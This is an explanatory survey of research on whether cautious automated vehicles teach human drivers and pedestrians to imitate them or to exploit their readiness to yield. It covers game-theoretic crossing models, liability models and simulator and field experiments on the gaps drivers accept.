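# Conservative AI agents as norm-setters in environments shared with humans

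## Cautious agents, shared norms and the two predictions

Automated agents increasingly work in places where people already have settled ways of dealing with one another, and designers often make these agents more careful than the people around them. A conservative agent is an AI agent that keeps larger safety margins, obeys the written rules, or gives way more readily than most people in the same setting. Researchers have mostly studied automated vehicles (AVs), which are cars that drive themselves or, in many experiments, cars that participants believe drive themselves. The best known are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

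Suppose a robotaxi and a human driver reach a four-way stop in San Francisco at the same moment, on streets that cross. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires the vehicle on the left to yield to the one on the right. In practice, the more assertive driver usually goes first, according to Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley in an NPR interview, Connecticut Public's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). She said that in the early days Waymo's cars would always let the other driver go.

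A person who meets such a car every morning could draw either of two lessons. The first is to wait. If enough cars on the road stop fully, take turns and keep to the limit, people may come to see this as the normal way to drive and do the same. The headline of an op-ed in Streetsblog California (2025) expressed the hope that Waymo may finally teach Americans the speed limit. In *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, a Waymo study, Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025) estimated that 82 fewer people would die each year in San Francisco and the Phoenix area if every driver kept to the limit on surface streets. The estimate uses a curve that earlier researchers fitted to crash records. On this curve, a change in mean speed multiplies the rate of fatal crashes by e raised to 0.08 times that change in kilometers per hour, so a drop of 5 km/h cuts fatal crashes by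 about a third. The study leaves open whether robotaxis would lead every driver to comply.

Drivers may instead learn to go first. A driver loses nothing by pushing past a car that always waits, and one who has noticed this has little reason to hang back. In a 2009 test, which The Week recounts from the New York Times, a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. Game theorists would call this a game of chicken, in which each side prefers to go first but both going is the worst outcome for both. Both predictions can also be true at once, since the same driver might slow down behind a robotaxi on one street and cut in front of it on the next.

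### What "conservative" runs together

"Cautious" can describe an agent that keeps wide safety margins, obeys written rules, or yields readily. Google's early self-driving cars did all three, which makes these traits easy to confuse. According to Fortune (2015), engineers had programmed the cars to keep a wide safety margin by braking at even minor threats, and to obey the law by stopping completely at stop signs and never crossing a double yellow line.

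A car that obeys the speed limit can still depart from local habit. Campolettano and colleagues used robotaxi sensors to measure the speeds of human drivers in free-flowing traffic over two dry weekdays in September 2024. Depending on the city and type of road, 33 to 49% of drivers were over the limit, and the 85th percentile speed (the speed that only the fastest 15% exceed) was 3.6 to 7.2 mph above it. A car that keeps to the limit there drives more slowly than a third to a half of the drivers around it. It is not an outlier, since at least half of them were not speeding either, but the drivers who end up behind it notice. It need not be timid in other ways, and may follow closely and take its turn promptly.

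Google's engineers moved toward that mixture early on. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, reported that on freeways the cars followed the vehicle ahead more closely than some driver-training manuals recommend, to keep other drivers from darting into the gap. At four-way stops they inched forward decisively when their turn came. The cars kept less distance and yielded less readily, but they still took their turn in order.

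Written rules can also conflict. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, gave an example in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). A driver should not cross a double yellow line and should not obstruct traffic, so a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must break one rule or the other. Some of what drivers expect of each other isn't written in any traffic code. Waymo (2016) described teaching its cars to hug the right side of a wide lane before a right turn, so that others could pass on the left while the car waited for pedestrians. Before that change, annoyed drivers had lined up behind the cars.

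The extreme case is a car that stops in a junction because it is unsure. It takes almost no risk itself but lets nobody through. On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. California's Vehicle Code applies much the same yield-to-the-right rule to a junction with dead signals as to a four-way stop (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*), and Waymo's cars treat such junctions as four-way stops. Sometimes, however, a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the reply. That evening there were more requests than the staff could keep up with. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some cars stayed stationary at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and that its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That count includes stops with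 other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the problem at the signals.

These differences matter for the two predictions because people can copy a speed or a full stop, but they can mainly take advantage of the readiness to yield and any gap wide enough to drive into.

### Norms, and what people may do with an agent's caution

Philosophers and psychologists commonly describe norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate or forbidden, enforced by social sanctions. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this description. A more workable definition for observing behavior is a pattern people follow because they expect others to follow it, and often because they expect disapproval if they do not.

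That definition contains two kinds of expectation, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes in *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, while normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A driver may believe that most cars on a certain road go ten over the limit, and may also believe that the driver behind will resent anyone who does not. Either belief can keep the driver speeding, even if he privately thinks people should slow down. Bicchieri calls a behavior a custom when neither kind of expectation matters, as when people put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbors do. She calls it a descriptive norm when people conform only because they believe that most others do.

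In an earlier book chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) also distinguished conventions from social norms. Conventions such as traffic rules mostly suit everyone's interest, since each person wants above all to do as the others do. Social norms often require people to give something up, and they hold only while each person expects enough others to follow them. Once that expectation fails, people go back to looking after themselves. Taking turns at a four-way stop has elements of both, because everyone wants to avoid a crash but somebody has to give up going first.

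On this account, a fleet of patient robotaxis could shift a norm by changing what drivers expect of "other cars". But people's expectations concern what Bicchieri calls a reference network, the people whose conduct or approval matters to the choice, and a driver may not count a robotaxi among them. Seeing a few people behave differently also seldom changes a descriptive norm, because most people's expectations have to change at about the same time. This happened in Sweden in September 1967, when traffic switched overnight from the left side of the road to the right. A robotaxi fleet that grows by a few hundred cars a year does not change most drivers' expectations at once.

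Imitation means people shift their behavior toward that of the agents around them. Imitators act on what they expect others to do, but as Bicchieri points out, those others need not expect to be imitated or even know that they are. Exploitation means taking priority, space or payoff from an agent because one expects it to give way or cooperate. An exploiter may simply be late for work and bear the machine no ill will. Both are forms of behavioral adaptation, a change in human behavior that a new system causes but its designers did not intend.

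Deliberate harassment, unlike exploitation, aims to hinder, damage or provoke the agent itself. Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, call it griefing, a word from online gaming, and use it for unexpected or aggressive treatment of AVs on the road, including vandalism. The more common word, "bullying", is used for both harassment and exploitation. Liu (2022), a researcher on driver behavior, defines it as improper or violent behavior "intended to cause damage or impede the operation of other vehicles", yet illustrates it with a driver who takes an AV's right of way to get ahead, which is exploitation. Press coverage also mixes the two. Gizmodo reported a complaint by Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, that drivers sometimes refused the company's test cars their turn at four-way stops, then described attacks on Waymo's cars in Arizona in which people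 slashed tires and pointed a gun. Slashing a tire gives the attacker no advantage in traffic, so making the car less ready to yield would not prevent it.

Disapproval normally restrains both kinds of behavior between people, but it may restrain them less when the target is a machine. *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* tested this by showing each of 956 people a video of a car braking suddenly and repeatedly in front of either an AV or a human driver. Viewers found the same aggression more acceptable when the target was an AV.

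### Measures and tests

Traffic research often uses three quantities. The critical gap is the smallest gap between vehicles, in seconds, that a driver is willing to enter. If drivers come to trust AVs to brake for them, their critical gap in front of an AV should shrink. Time headway is the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point, which measures how closely people follow. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles, or of any population, that are automated agents.

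A change in any of these numbers can mean very different things. It helps to ask whether people behave differently toward the agent, whether they behave differently toward each other, and whether the change lasts after the agent is gone.

A driver stuck behind a robotaxi going exactly 25 mph may have slowed only because there is no way past, and may speed up again as soon as the robotaxi turns off. Campolettano and colleagues measured only oncoming traffic because a robotaxi might slow the vehicles travelling in its own direction. This precaution deals only with the effect on nearby cars. If San Francisco's drivers had already begun to copy robotaxis everywhere, oncoming cars would have been slower too, and the study would have counted their speeds as normal human driving.

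Someone who exploits robotaxis by cutting in front of them but waits politely for everyone else has learned how robotaxis behave, and the norm among people is intact. This person must be able to recognize a robotaxi, so it matters whether an AV can be identified by its sensors, a sticker or its brand. It would be more serious if the habits people form with machines carried over to other people, who did not agree to be the ones who wait.

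An experiment with assisted driving suggests that the second and third questions are worth asking. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people remotely steer small robotic vehicles in a game where one of them had to give way. Automatic braking made people more willing to let the other through. Automatic steering stopped the pairs from developing any reciprocity, and Sony CSL, the laboratory where Kasahara works, notes that the effect remained after the assistance had ended. The machine was helping the driver rather than acting as a separate cautious agent on the road, but it still changed how two people treated each other.

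### The 2016 study of what drivers said they would do

Engineers worried about pushy drivers before social scientists did. In 2014 Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a software team on Google's cars, told Johnson that if a car is always yielding, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day." The idea reached a wider public two years later through *Autonomous Vehicles* (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, 2016), a study by the London School of Economics and the tire maker Goodyear. The study included six focus groups of eight people each, two in Britain, two in Poland and one each in Germany and Spain, and an online survey of about 12,000 drivers in 11 European countries.

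Both predictions came up in the focus groups. One British participant expected AVs to stop for anything, "so you're going to mug them right off" and drive around them. Another thought drivers would be "overwhelmed by niceness", and a third comment was that people's own driving might change over time. Tennant and colleagues linked the hopeful remarks to their finding from the previous year that considerate driving encourages consideration in others, which they had called a "ripple effect".

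In the survey, Tennant and colleagues used 14 questions to score each respondent's openness to AVs and 12 more to score how cooperative or combative they were as drivers. More combative drivers tended to be more open to AVs. A quarter of all respondents said that they at least sometimes force their way into a merging queue, and 64% of that group fell in the top half of the openness scale, compared with the 50% expected if there were no connection. The researchers suggested that such drivers "perhaps" see AVs as easier to deal with than humans. This is a guess, and combative drivers might welcome AVs for another reason, such as not enjoying their encounters with other drivers.

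Press reports left out most of this caution. GeekWire wrote that the study found aggressive drivers "will likely take advantage" of AVs. TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* attributed the "mug them" remark to the more aggressive drivers in the survey, although it came from a focus group. It also quoted a participant who planned to overtake all the time because AVs would be "sticking to the rules". Six years later, Liu was still using almost the same sentence in a lecture as an example of bullying an AV.

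The study recorded what people said about a situation that hardly any of them had been in. Tennant and colleagues acknowledged that few people had ever sat in an AV and many had never seen one on the road. Respondents' opinions also changed easily. At the start of the questionnaire, 41% felt uncomfortable about driving alongside AVs and 29% felt comfortable. About 20 minutes later, after only answering questions on the subject, 32% felt uncomfortable and 34% felt comfortable. People who change their minds that fast about sharing a road with AVs may not know how they would treat one at a junction. Wang, Xiao and Liang were still analyzing drivers' stated intention to bully AVs in 2026, when people in several cities met driverless cars every day and researchers could observe how they behaved.

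## Why a vehicle that always yields invites others to go first

When a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing at the same time, they play the same game of chicken as two drivers at a four-way stop, except that the pedestrian has far more to lose. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, gave hypothetical payoffs for this game. Going first is worth 1 to either side, and waiting is worth −1. If both go, they collide, and the payoff is −100 for the vehicle's side and −1,000 for the pedestrian. Each cell below gives the pedestrian's payoff and then the vehicle's.

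| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Pedestrian walks | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |

Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own move. In one, the pedestrian walks and the vehicle yields; in the other, the pedestrian waits and the vehicle drives on. The payoffs alone do not determine which one people end up in, so the outcome depends largely on local custom. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that stepping out is riskier where pedestrians always wait, which gives everyone another reason to wait.

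If a vehicle always yields, the right-hand column no longer applies, and the pedestrian gets −1 for waiting and 1 for walking, whatever the local custom. The pedestrian does not need to be certain, since Şahin and colleagues calculated that, with these payoffs, walking is the better choice once the chance that the vehicle will yield exceeds 99.8%.

### Millard-Ball's model and three futures

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) applies this game to whole cities. Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, starts from the risk pedestrians already take when they cross a street. Hardly any driver wants to hit them, but the next one might be drunk or looking at a phone. He thinks every pedestrian implicitly answers the question "what are the odds of survival?" before crossing (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's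 *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). A small chance of meeting such a driver is enough to keep people on the curb, even where they have the right of way.

AVs remove most of that chance. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a blog post about the article, Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which AVs cannot do. Pedestrians gain by being unpredictable, since one step off the curb forces a risk-averse car to slow down. The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) quotes him comparing the passenger's trip to a drive among "unaccompanied five-year-old children."

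Millard-Ball sketches three futures. In the first, pedestrians dominate city centers. They cross wherever they like, cars crawl, and passengers get out at the edge of downtown because walking is quicker. In the second, governments protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing off sidewalks and ticketing jaywalkers, and pedestrians who break the law bear most of the liability when a car hits them. People would hesitate at the curb again, this time for fear of a fine. In the third, travelers keep driving themselves. Pedestrians still can't be sure that a human driver will stop, so human drivers get through town faster, and some travelers would give up watching Netflix on the way to work for a quicker trip. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, Millard-Ball thinks that none of the three may fully come about.

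Cautious vehicles will set no norm if their caution leads people to stick with human-driven cars. Millard-Ball suggests that AVs might make congestion worse by cutting in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

### How many AVs it takes

According to TransportXtra, the prediction holds only if pedestrians can either recognize AVs or meet "sufficiently few human drivers in the mix". A hypothetical example shows how different those two cases are.

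Suppose a pedestrian gains b by going first instead of waiting, and loses L if the vehicle hits them. If the vehicle fails to yield with probability q, the expected gain from stepping out is (1 − q)b − qL, which is positive when q is below b/(b + L). In the table above, walking is better than waiting by 2 if the vehicle yields and worse by 999 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. This matches the earlier 99.8% figure, since stepping out is worthwhile only if the vehicle yields more than about 99.8% of the time.

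Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers fail to yield 1% of the time and AVs never do. If every car has a human driver, the risk is ten times the 0.1% that the pedestrian will accept, so the pedestrian waits. If AVs make up a share a of traffic and look like any other car, the risk from the next vehicle is 0.01 × (1 − a). When half the cars are AVs, the risk is still 0.5%, five times the limit. It drops below 0.1% only when AVs exceed 90% of traffic. Pedestrians who can tell the cars apart don't need AVs to reach that share, because they can step out in front of the first AV they meet and still wait for human drivers.

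Whether pedestrians can recognize AVs therefore affects who bears the consequences as well as when they start. A recognizable fleet changes pedestrians' behavior immediately, but only toward itself. With an unrecognizable fleet, pedestrians' behavior doesn't change for years, because any car might still have a human driver. Once more than 90% of cars are AVs, pedestrians step out in front of every car, including those with human drivers, who still fail to stop one time in a hundred. The AVs' caution has then changed how pedestrians treat human drivers without changing anyone's manners or values.

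The 90% figure comes from the invented numbers. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) observe in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that a real crash is usually millions of times worse than losing a second of commuting time. If L is a million times b, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart would wait until AVs made up 99.99% of traffic. With numbers like these, whether people exploit AVs on a mixed street depends almost entirely on whether they can recognize one.

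### Sequential chicken

In the simple game of chicken, each side makes one decision. On a street, the encounter lasts several seconds, and each side watches the other speed up or slow down. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) split the encounter into turns in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* and called the result sequential chicken.

Two agents approach the same crossing point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. They can't swerve, and they can signal only through their speed. Each turn of delay is a small loss, and a collision is a very large one.

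The solution works backward from the crossing. Write y and x for the number of squares that each agent still has to go, and v(y, x) for what the two can expect from that position if both play as well as possible. The next turn must lead to one of four positions:

| | Second agent slow | Second agent fast |
|---|---|---|
| First agent slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| First agent fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

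This is another two-by-two game. At the crossing, the values are the penalties for a crash or for the delay so far. Anyone who knows those values can solve the games one step farther out, use the answers to solve the games beyond them, and continue back to any starting distance. Some of these games have several equilibria, and road users who have never met have no shared history to help them choose one. Fox and colleagues therefore added a selection rule, which they call meta-strategy convergence.

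If both agents are equally far from the crossing and pick the same speed, they are still level on the next turn. To pass safely, one has to go fast while the other goes slow. But if either could predict that the other would slow down, it would speed up every time. The best strategies are therefore random, and occasionally the agents' choices will match turn after turn until they collide. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, optimal behavior for both sides must include some chance of a crash. Camara and colleagues remark that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones. This is because two road users who keep slowing down for each other also stay level all the way to the crossing.

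An agent that never risks contact will always be the one to slow down in this game, so the other side's best reply is to go fast on every turn. One such meeting delays the vehicle by only a few seconds, but on a busy street each following pedestrian has the same reason to go first. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, conclude that if all pedestrians behave this way, the vehicle will make no progress at all. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It requires a steady flow of pedestrians, so it applies to a crowded shopping street but hardly at all to a suburban road.

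A vehicle that plays the game optimally refuses to yield now and then, and that small threat makes some pedestrians wait. When the model makes a crash worse for one side, that side yields more often. Camara and Fox suggest that this is part of the appeal of a heavy SUV, since other road users tend to get out of its way. A robotaxi as heavy as an SUV gains no advantage from its weight in this game once everybody knows it will stop. No responsible engineer would program a car to hit someone occasionally, so later proposals involve milder penalties.

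### Drivers who pay less attention

People can take advantage of another road user's caution by going first, or just by paying less attention. Economists use the term moral hazard when people take less care because something else has made carelessness less risky for them. This is a form of behavioral adaptation, but a driver who glances at a phone near an AV has not taken priority or space from it.

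*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this as a game with a leader and followers. The AV manufacturer moves first and decides how much to spend on sensors, which sets the AVs' level of care. Human drivers then choose how careful to be, weighing the effort against their expected crash losses. Two human drivers who meet choose at the same time.

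In the model's base case, the probability of a crash is 1/(10c₁ + 10c₂ + 1), where c₁ and c₂ are the two parties' care levels. Under this formula, extra care by a driver reduces the risk less when the AV is more careful, which explains the drivers' response. If a driver's care is 0.5 and the AV's is 1, the driver can lower the crash probability from 1 in 16 to 1 in 17, or about 0.37 percentage points, by raising their care to 0.6. If the AV's care is 2, the same increase lowers the probability from 1 in 26 to 1 in 27, or only about 0.14 points.

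When Di and colleagues solved the model, human drivers took less care around AVs than around each other. As AVs' share of traffic grew to about 70%, the manufacturer made them more careful, and drivers became less careful in response. Beyond 70%, both trends reversed slightly. Crashes between AVs and human drivers were most frequent when AVs made up about half of traffic, which is when the two kinds of vehicle meet most often. Total crashes still fell as AVs became more common, because the AVs' extra care more than offset the drivers' reduced care. Cheaper sensors also made AVs more careful and drivers less so, and total crashes again fell.

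Human drivers' care toward one another stayed constant because drivers in the model always know whether they are facing an AV or a person, and choose a separate level of care for each. The result therefore can't show whether a habit of taking less care around AVs would spread to encounters with people. Di and colleagues also chose their cost parameters to guarantee a single equilibrium, rather than estimating them from how drivers react to AVs. The fall in total crashes shows that lower attention need not cancel the safety gain, but it is not a forecast of what will happen on real roads.

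In a model of rear-end crashes by Chatterjee and Davis (2013), summarized by Di and colleagues, human drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as the proportion of AVs rises. This offsets part of the expected reduction in crashes.

### Do people calculate like this?

All these models assume that people weigh gains and losses well. Kalantari, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, connected a walk-in pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator and had 32 pairs of people meet at virtual crossings. Behavior varied greatly from pair to pair. A model from behavioral game theory, which does not assume perfect calculation, had prediction errors 70% lower than the baseline model's at marked crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. Kalantari and colleagues concluded that road users cannot be expected to follow the Nash equilibrium.

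Sequential chicken requires both sides to randomize in exactly the right proportions, which is a serious problem if people can't do so. Millard-Ball's argument requires only that pedestrians notice that a certain kind of car always stops. Even people who are bad at game theory can learn that in a week. Locals may have learned it during an automated minibus trial in France and Greece that Camara and colleagues mention. They reportedly began pushing in front of the minibuses, some of them for fun.

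Every threshold above depends on how much risk people will accept to save a given amount of time, which is harder to establish. Camara and colleagues had 16 people play sequential chicken as a board game. The players' choices implied that they cared more about saving time than about avoiding a crash, and they had more collisions when the winner received two chocolates and the runner-up one. Camara and Fox report two later attempts to measure this tradeoff. When pairs of people walked toward each other in a laboratory, they appeared to consider a collision about as bad as a three-second delay. When participants faced a virtual car in a headset, they would accept almost any delay to avoid a crash. The headset result is the most believable of the three, although the virtual car could not hurt anyone.

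### Trust in the brakes

Pedestrians act on their belief about q, and they have few chances to check it. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* noted that Millard-Ball had not yet tried stepping in front of an AV. "I want to," he said, but he always saw them a bit too late.

Even a perfectly cautious car needs room to stop. Camara and Fox call the distance within which nobody can prevent a collision the crash zone. Its length is the distance a vehicle covers while reacting plus its braking distance, or vt + v²/(2μg), where v is the vehicle's speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tires and g the acceleration of gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.7 (illustrative values for a dry road), the zone is about 21 meters long at 50 km/h and 9 meters at 30 km/h. The next stretch is the trust zone, where the car can still stop but a pedestrian who steps out can no longer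 get out of the way and relies entirely on the car. Millard-Ball likewise limits his claim to places where speeds and sight lines leave enough braking distance. His prediction should therefore hold best on slow, dense streets, which also have enough pedestrians to keep a car from moving.

Şahin and colleagues tested how people behave when they fully trust AVs to yield. They told 36 participants in a virtual-reality game that AVs would always yield and that human drivers might not, then had them deliver pizzas across a busy road. Participants crossed in front of an oncoming AV about 73% of the time and in front of a human-driven car 26% of the time. In a second analysis, which covered encounters where people could get the human driver to stop by gesturing, the rates were 71% for AVs and 72% for human drivers. This comparison is less reliable than the first because participants' own choices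 partly determined which trials it included. It still suggests that people stepped out because they felt safe, not because they looked down on a machine. Because participants were told that AVs would always yield, the experiment cannot show how quickly people on a real street would come to believe it.

### Courtesy, disapproval and the law

The payoff table does not account for courtesy. Millard-Ball told The Register that "some people will let autonomous vehicles through". This may be enough on a quiet street, but it helps little in a crowd, because a car can move only when everybody lets it. If each of ten pedestrians at a crossing has an independent 80% chance of letting the car through, the chance that all ten do so is about 11%.

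Şahin and colleagues object that the usual model also leaves out punishment. Breaking a rule can bring a fine or an angry look, and they add this penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, to the pedestrian's calculation. If the expected penalty is k, stepping out in front of a car that always stops is worthwhile only if the pedestrian's gain, b, is greater than k. A fine worth 20 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught gives a k of 2, so a pedestrian who stands to gain 1 will wait, even though the car poses no danger. Once AVs remove the fear of injury, modest sanctions could provide most of the remaining deterrence.

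The pizza game partly supports this. Participants crossed 16% of the time with a virtual police officer present and 38% of the time when alone, although the officer stopped them in only half of such trials. A virtual mother and child waiting at the curb made no overall difference. Ordinary disapproval may be weaker still when the victim is an AV, because viewers in the study of braking in front of AVs found aggression toward them more acceptable.

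Şahin and colleagues also suggest that the damage could spread to encounters between human drivers. If drivers routinely ignored the yield-to-the-right rule when facing AVs, they argue, people would trust the rule less with each other and would have to negotiate each crossing. They offer no data for this, and it conflicts with the threshold example, where people who recognize AVs go on treating human drivers as before. Which prediction is right depends on whether drivers think of yielding to AVs and yielding to human drivers as the same habit.

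Much of the pedestrian behavior these models predict at crosswalks is legal. "In most urban areas, pedestrians have many more rights than they actually assert," Millard-Ball said in CityLab's *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians* (2016). Some don't cross even when they have the light, for fear of being hit. When such a person starts walking in front of robotaxis, they are following the written law instead of the custom of deferring to cars, and the robotaxi loses nothing it was entitled to. If the same person crosses mid-block against the rules, they take priority that belongs to the car. Both are wins for the pedestrian in the payoff table, so counting how often people go first in front of AVs does not separate exploitation from compliance unless the study also records who had the right of way.

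## How people merge and cross in front of automated vehicles

A driver waiting to pull out of a side road faces much the same decision as a pedestrian at the curb. Both must judge whether they have time to go before an approaching car arrives, partly by guessing what that car will do if the gap turns out to be tight. Drivers may guess differently when the car is an AV, and measuring their critical gaps is one way to find out.

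### One car, with and without a sticker

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested this on a straight 3 km road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands that carries about 30 vehicles an hour. Over three days in July 2020, 18 men drove their own cars there and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius driven by the same professional driver. On some runs the Prius looked like any other car. On others it had a "Self-driving" sticker on its side and a fake lidar, the laser scanner that many AVs carry, on its roof, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were harder to see. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design, because participants think they are dealing with a machine while a person operates it. The Prius moved in the same way on every run, so the design separates the effect of the label from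 the effect of how the car drives.

Each run began with the participant parked beside the road while the Prius approached at a steady 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. For safety, he waited until the Prius had passed before pulling out, then followed it for about a kilometer at up to 60 km/h. The Prius then slowed to 40 km/h, which prompted him to overtake and merge back in front of it. After one practice run, each man made three runs with the ordinary-looking car and six with the supposed AV, in mixed order.

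Critical gaps were smaller in front of the supposed AV (p = 0.001). The car held its speed every time, so the participants had seen nothing to suggest that it would brake for them. They were acting on what they already believed about self-driving cars.

Before the last three AV runs, the researchers gave the men a short written note. Nine read that the self-driving vehicle "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely" and could predict what others would do. Eight read that it could not always fully detect its surroundings, and one got no note because of a technical problem. Among the men who read the favorable note, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, so at 40 km/h they let the car come about 14 meters closer before deciding it was too late to go. The drop from the last run before the note to the first run after it was barely significant (p = 0.042). The unfavorable note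 had no measurable effect. Participants said they felt safe because someone was sitting in the car and could take over, so the test measured their trust in a machine with a human backup.

After reading the favorable note, drivers also merged back closer to the supposed AV when they overtook it, leaving 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had read nothing about it. Both figures come from AV runs, so they show the effect of the note, not the sticker, although Soni and colleagues describe this headway in their abstract as shorter in front of the AV than in front of the ordinary car. Among men who followed the AV before passing it, the headway after passing also shrank from one AV run to the next, which may be an early sign of learning. Following distance did not change.

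The evidence is mixed on whether trust explains why participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposed AV. On average, they reported trusting it no more than the ordinary car. Within the AV runs, however, higher reported trust went with smaller critical gaps, and the favorable note raised trust slightly, from 7.9 to 8.4.

The sample was small and unusual. All 18 participants were experienced male drivers, and 12 worked in science, technology or engineering. They indicated gaps by hand signal, and a wrong signal had no consequences, so these gaps may have been smaller than those they would really have entered. The researchers had shown them pictures of both versions of the car beforehand, so they could easily guess the purpose of the test. Ten runs on one day also can't show how people would behave after a year of meeting such cars.

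### Drivers in a hurry, and drivers who did not care

Trende and colleagues (2019) had found a similar effect in a simulator, where they put 17 drivers in Germany under time pressure at a virtual intersection. According to Soni and colleagues' summary, drivers were more likely to accept a gap in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car. Reddy (2025) notes in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, that Trende and colleagues had told the drivers that AVs avoid collisions, although every car in the simulation drove in a similar way. People on a real street would have to pick up that belief from experience or the news.

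Recognizing an AV does not always change behavior. Fuest and colleagues (2020) had people drive on a simulated highway with roadworks, traffic jams and lane changes, and marked the AVs in only some conditions. Marking made no difference to how often drivers changed lanes, how long they waited before doing so or how closely they followed. Most drivers still said they would prefer AVs to be marked.

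These results need not conflict. The drivers in Trende's study had a reason to hurry and had been promised that the AV would not hit them. Marking a car as automated is of little use to drivers who are in no rush or who know nothing about how such cars drive.

### Learning an AV's habits on the way to the junction

Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) varied the AVs' mark and driving style separately in a larger experiment, reported in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*. They did not tell drivers how the AVs would behave, so drivers had to find out while driving.

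Of the 114 people who came to the Delft simulator, 12 felt too sick or could not finish, and the researchers excluded seven more for driving abnormally or ignoring instructions. The remaining 95 drove a virtual route of motorway and regional roads that ended in three T-intersections. At each one, they stopped at a sign, then turned onto the main road when they saw a gap they were willing to take. Along the way, they received messages that they were running a few minutes late.

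The researchers assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group met "defensive" AVs, which stayed 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead. Another met "aggressive" AVs, which stayed 1.5 seconds behind, and the third met a mixture. Each participant drove four scenarios in random order: one with no AVs, one with AVs that looked like ordinary cars, one with AVs that were recognizable as AVs, and one with recognizable AVs that drove like humans. In the three scenarios with AVs, half the cars were AVs.

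"Aggressive" is a relative term here. The aggressive AVs left as much room as the most careful of the simulated human drivers, who kept between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. They also kept to the speed limit, unlike many of the human drivers. In later chapters of the dissertation, Reddy more accurately calls them "less defensive".

At the junctions, all traffic on the main road arrived at random gaps of 3 to 10 seconds, however the AVs had driven before then. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from what drivers had learned earlier on the route.

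Nobody can observe a driver's critical gap directly, but if the driver is consistent, it lies between the longest gap they rejected and the gap they accepted. The researchers used 948 accepted gaps and 2,092 rejected ones to estimate the distribution of critical gaps statistically. The table gives the average critical gaps in seconds, leaving out the mixed group.

| | After driving among defensive AVs | After driving among aggressive AVs |
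|---|---|---|
| Merging in front of a marked AV | 6.15 | 6.86 |
| Merging in front of a human-driven car, in traffic with marked AVs | 6.66 | 6.69 |
| Merging in traffic with unmarked AVs | 6.53 | 6.31 |

When AVs were marked, people needed a gap 0.7 seconds shorter in front of defensive AVs than in front of aggressive ones. But when AVs were unmarked, drivers who had been among defensive AVs needed slightly larger gaps than those who had been among aggressive ones. Neither the mark alone nor the driving style alone had a significant effect on the gaps people accepted.

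### Why recognition decides between exploitation and imitation

A driver might spend ten minutes on a road where half the cars leave long gaps. If the cars all look alike, the driver can only conclude that traffic there is relaxed. The driver then changes their expectations of other cars in general and adjusts their own driving to match, which Reddy calls the effect of imitation.

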